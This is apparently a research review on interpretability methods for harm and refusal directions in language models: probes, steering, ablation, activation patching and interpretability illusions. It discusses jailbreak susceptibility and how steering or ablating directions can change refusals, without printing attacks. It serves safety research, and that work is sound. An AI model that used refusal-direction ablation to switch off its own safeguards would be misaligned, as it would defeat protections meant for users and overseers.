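*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found this in almost all the models it examined. The researchers gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data mixtures. Following Zhao and colleagues, they computed each model's harm direction at the last instruction token, using 256 harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections and 256 harmless prompts from Alpaca.

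They then grouped prompts by their last token and measured how much of the variation in the harm scores lay between the groups:

η² = 1 − (variance within groups / total variance)

Suppose two prompts ending in a full stop score 0 and 2, and two ending in "it" score 9 and 11. The variance within each group is 1 and the total variance is 21.25, so the last token accounts for 95% of the variance in scores (η² = 0.95).

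At layer 13, η² was between 0.97 and 0.99 in 71 of the 75 pretraining runs. In the other four it was between 0.03 and 0.05. Many rare last tokens can inflate this measure, since a group with only one prompt has no internal variation. But the low values in those four runs show that the grouping alone didn't produce the high ones.

A likely cause is the way the prompts used to compute the directions ended. Of the harmful prompts, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A classifier that checked only this would label 82.5% of the prompts correctly. The 84% is also hard to reconcile with Llorente-Saguer's count, in which every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop. Chang and colleagues decided not to use the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction, and they don't know what it measures in the four exceptional runs.

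Differences between two models' harm scores were also poor predictors of which model would refuse a given jailbreak. The correlation was never stronger than 0.14, compared with 0.575 for the refusal direction at the last prompt token of layer 13. Either a harm concept distinct from refusal or a direction that encodes punctuation could produce this contrast.

The last token may confound the harm scores less than η² suggests. Chang and colleagues' main analyses use 3,212 jailbreak prompts, all of which contain a harmful request. If they calculated η² on those prompts, harm would have varied little, so the last token could account for most of the variation in scores even if the scores also depended on harm. When they subtracted the average score for each last token, the remaining harm scores still had a mean correlation of 0.74 between pretraining runs in 21 of the data mixtures. The runs therefore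 shared some other signal, which might be harm, topic or another feature of the text.

Zhao and colleagues used larger models, in which the last token may matter less. But if their harmful prompts also tended to end differently from their harmless ones, this difference could reproduce much of the four-group result. Accepted harmful prompts would be closer to refused harmful ones because they end the same way. The pattern would disappear at the last prompt token, which is the same for every prompt.

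The reply inversion result is harder to explain by how the prompts end. If the direction encoded only whether a prompt ends in a word, it is not obvious why it would make a model say that a cake recipe could cause harm. The direction in Zhao and colleagues' models probably contains something more, though it could still be a mixture in which the prompt's ending produces the clusters and another component changes the answer. Repeating both experiments on prompts with identical final tokens would show whether the same component produces the clusters and changes the answer.

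## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Most researchers who train harm probes never test whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. The reply inversion task does test this, and steering with a harm direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm. Without such a test, we don't know whether the information affects the model's behaviour, even if the probe is perfectly accurate.

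### How readable information can be idle

Later layers read the residual stream through matrices of weights. A matrix W ignores a change v to the activations h if Wv = 0, because then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

A probe has its own weights, so it can read a direction that no later layer uses. The information along that direction might be a trace of the prompt's wording or left over from a calculation in earlier layers.

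In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made an early systematic test of whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. They removed the property from BERT's activations and measured whether BERT got worse at predicting words. To remove it, they trained a linear classifier to detect the property, deleted the directions that the classifier read, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

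One of the properties was whether a word begins a phrase. A linear probe detected this with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing the property from BERT's last layer did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from the particular directions removed.

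Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy on a property had almost no correlation with how much removing that property hurt word prediction. Six is a small number, but the phrase result alone shows that a probe can accurately read information that the rest of the model doesn't need.

A finding that a model doesn't need some information applies only to the layer and task tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In this experiment, BERT could also see the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. A harm probe could likewise read information that the model has already used, or that matters only for a task the experimenter didn't test.

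### Tracing what feeds a toxicity score

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied toxicity, which is closer to harmfulness than grammar is. They asked which parts of a model's computation produce a probe's score, and whether the same parts produce the next token. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, in five steps.

1. They trained difference-in-means probes on 5,000 toxic sentences and 5,000 non-toxic ones from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with detoxified versions. At layer 22, the probe was right 90% of the time.
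2. They approximated the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a substitute network that breaks an MLP's output into a sum of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each responds to some pattern in the text, such as swear words.
3. For each prompt, they held the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed. The effect of one feature on anything later in the model then becomes a matter of multiplying and adding. If a feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 2.5 to the probe's score, the feature contributes 10.
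4. They traced these contributions twice, once to the probe's score and once to the model's score for a next token. Each time, they kept only the features that together explained 80% of the effect.
5. They compared the two lists, removed the features found on only one list or on both, and measured the probe's score and the most likely next token again.

The table gives the results for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, from 50 prompts.

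| Features removed | Approximate number | Probe's score | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102.5 | 0% |
| On the probe's list only | 190 | 41.3 | 0% |
| On the next token's list only | 347 | 101.8 | 100% |
| On both lists | 166 | 36.5 | 38% |

Removing the probe-only features cut the probe's score by 60% but didn't change any next token. The score stayed almost the same after removing the output-only features, although every next token changed. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents the concept and produces its output through separable computations.

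Removing the features on only one list had a similar result in Llama-3.2-1B, but removing the shared features raised the toxicity score instead of lowering it and changed 78% of next tokens. The result was also less clear for truthfulness in Gemma, where removing the probe-only features changed 25% of next tokens.

### What the toxicity result supports

The experiment is good evidence that much of a probe's score can come from features with little influence on the next token. It is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use toxicity, partly because the probe also depends heavily on features that help determine the output. Intervening on these shared features lowered the score even more than intervening on the probe-only features did.

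How the researchers chose the features also makes the separation less surprising. A feature counted as probe-only if it was not among those that explained most of the next token, so removing it was unlikely to change that token. The output-only features were the ones that most supported the token, so removing hundreds of them was likely to change it. Removing the same number of random features would have shown how easily the next token changed, but the researchers report no such comparison.

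The information may also remain when the score falls. Palit and colleagues measured the score of one existing probe, so a new probe might still have detected toxicity in what remained, and later layers might have used it. Elazar and colleagues instead kept deleting directions until new classifiers failed.

The next token is also a narrow measure of whether the model uses what the probe reads. A token can remain the most likely one while its probability falls from 90% to 40%, and toxicity could affect the tone or content of the text many tokens later. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform", after which a model might predict "removed". They offer this as a case where the model represents toxicity without expressing it, but the model could be predicting "removed" because it recognised the message as toxic.

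Both models are small and appear to be base models, which have not been trained to refuse toxic prompts. In a chat model, the same information might strongly affect the first word of the reply.

Toxic text also differs from harmful requests. A polite question about making a bomb is harmful but not toxic, and an insult can be toxic without requesting anything. Palit and colleagues argue that ParaDetox keeps the probe from relying on topic, since both sentences in a pair have the same meaning. But the two sentences still differ in their offensive words, and two features in the first layer carried most of the signal the researchers found in the toxicity score. One responds to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. The researchers describe the computation as "lexically grounded". So this probe, which gives the clearest demonstration that a probe can read information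 the model only partly uses, seems to detect mostly wording.

### Steering outside the normal range

Steering is a more direct test of whether the model uses what the probe reads, but it can also create an effect that the model never produces on real prompts. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. Later layers then have to process a vector unlike those they received in training.

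*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to a model's activations almost surely produces activations that no prompt would produce. This is true of even a tiny random vector, because there are only countably many prompts. The difference between these activations and those a prompt would produce matters only if it changes how the later layers work.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network in which an intervention can change the output by activating a normally inactive unit. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive, and to class B otherwise. The third unit is zero for every natural input. The researchers computed the difference in means between the classes, the same calculation that gives a harm direction, and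 added it to the two class B inputs. Both changed to class A, but one changed entirely because the third unit became active. The experiment would look like a success, although the network never uses that unit to recognise class A on natural inputs.

A harm direction could cause refusals in the same way. If adding it makes a model refuse to give a cake recipe, the direction is enough to cause a refusal under those conditions, but this doesn't show that the same computation causes refusals of real harmful requests.

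Failed steering is also ambiguous. Harm directions from the earliest Olmo 3 checkpoints separated harmful from harmless prompts but tended to produce gibberish when used to steer the final model. This could mean that the model didn't use those directions or that steering pushed its activations too far. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering on questions such as which day is four days after Monday. Moving activations in a straight line took them away from the region that natural inputs occupy, while moving them along a curve fitted to that region gave outputs more like the model's normal ones. Straight-line steering can therefore misrepresent how a model uses a concept, even when the model does represent it.

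Ablation has the same problem. Suppose harmless prompts score around 5 along a direction and harmful ones around 9. Ablation sets every score to 0, which may be far outside the range of either class. If refusals disappear, the cause could be the loss of the harm information or the unusual value that replaced it. If refusals persist, the model may be using a redundant copy of that information, or a normally inactive backup component may have switched on.

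### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can predict a property and change the output when someone intervenes on it, even though the model normally computes the output some other way. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

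h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output ignores the first unit. The second unit is always 0, but it would affect the output if it changed. The third unit carries the input to the output.

Now consider the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two units that play no part in the normal computation. A probe along v recovers x perfectly, because the first unit contains x. To test whether the direction matters, an experimenter can run the network on x = 1 and replace the activation's component along v with its value from a run on x = 5. This technique is called activation patching. The component rises by 4/√2, which changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

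y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The patched network behaves as if its input were 5. The direction has passed both a probing test and a causal test, even though the signal normally travels through the third unit. The difference along the ignored unit determined the size of the patch, and the patch activated the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and the text continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is "Mary". They searched for directions that encode which name comes first, once inside an MLP and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

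| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Without the ignored part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference for the correct name. The researchers also found an effective direction inside the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, so an effect there need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

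They recommend intervening in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given token has to go through it. If the intervention is inside an MLP, the real signal can bypass it. Most harm and refusal directions come from the residual stream, so this objection is weaker for them. Grant and colleagues' example still applies in the residual stream, because an unusual vector can activate normally inactive units in later layers.

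### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the term "illusion" and the evidence for it. They had helped develop the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, and they think the supposed illusions reflect how networks distribute information across units.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for illusions also rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the obvious real pathway. But part of the direction (0, 0, 1) lies in the null space of the output weights, where changes don't affect the output. When they removed that part, the patch kept only 20% of its effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

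The figure depends on leaving the direction shorter after removing part of it. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues instead rescaled what remained to length 1 in their experiments, and with that rescaling both directions keep all of their effect. With or without rescaling, Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the genuine pathway in this network.

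Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this kind of result in their original paper. They argued that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. They also ran an experiment on factual recall, fitting each direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just produce the answer it was fitted to produce.

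Part of the disagreement is about which units of a network are real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the illusory direction looks genuine after a rotation of the three hidden units, but they call it illusory because they treat individual units and components, such as MLPs, as meaningful divisions of the network. Whichever view is right, a change in behaviour after an intervention on a harmfulness direction shows only that the direction can influence the model. Further evidence is needed to show that the model relies on that direction when it processes ordinary requests.

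### How often interventions succeed the wrong way

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and became active only when an intervention pushed the activations outside their usual range. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to tell which interventions had succeeded because of them.

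The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". Interventions optimised to change the answer were especially likely to exploit the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when individual units could reveal these pathways, 81–100% of the successful optimised interventions depended mainly on the pathways. This is more worrying for a refusal direction chosen for its effect on refusals than for a harm direction computed only from labels.

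In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. The figure was about 30% for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when the search deliberately excluded the genuine directions. The problem may therefore be rare in practice, although this check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its natural range. Nobody has made the same measurement for harm.

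### Controls that make an intervention more informative

Making a change of equal size along random directions tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. When Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT to erase grammatical relations, its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop came from removing so many directions rather than from erasing grammatical relations.

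Random directions are a weaker control when only a single direction is tested. Activations usually vary little along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, so ablating it removes almost nothing. A stronger control would be the difference in mean activations for an unrelated label, such as long versus short prompts, scaled to the same norm as the harm direction. If steering with this control caused as many refusals, the harm direction's effect would be weak evidence that the model uses information about harm.

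Elazar and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed a property, gave its correct value back to the model and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. After ablating a harm direction, an experimenter could likewise supply the correct harm label and check whether the model's behaviour recovers.

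Keeping scores within their natural range guards against effects that depend on extreme activations. In the earlier example, where harmless prompts score 5 and harmful ones 9, an experimenter could lower a harmful prompt's score to 5 instead of 0, and raise a harmless one's to 9 instead of 20. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses a version of this, restricting the steered score to a fixed range. Without such limits, the model's text can become repetitive and less fluent, so a loss of fluency is a warning sign that the activations may be too extreme.

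But keeping a score within its range isn't enough. In Liu and Chen's experiments on the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism often produced activations closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did. The researchers' detectors were also unreliable on planted pathways that kept every unit in its normal range and made only the combination unusual. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating the intervention in different contexts, because a change that seems harmless in one context can alter the output in another.

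Measuring outcomes other than refusal is particularly important for harm, because a drop in refusals can't show whether the ablated direction carried a judgement of harm or only triggered refusal. A judgement of harm should also affect which of two requests the model rates as more dangerous and whether it adds a safety warning to an answer. If ablation stops the refusals but the model still ranks requests correctly by danger, the direction probably controls refusal, and the model still has information about harm elsewhere. If the danger rankings also get worse, but the model ranks the same requests by length or difficulty as well as before, that is much better evidence that the model was using the direction to judge harm.
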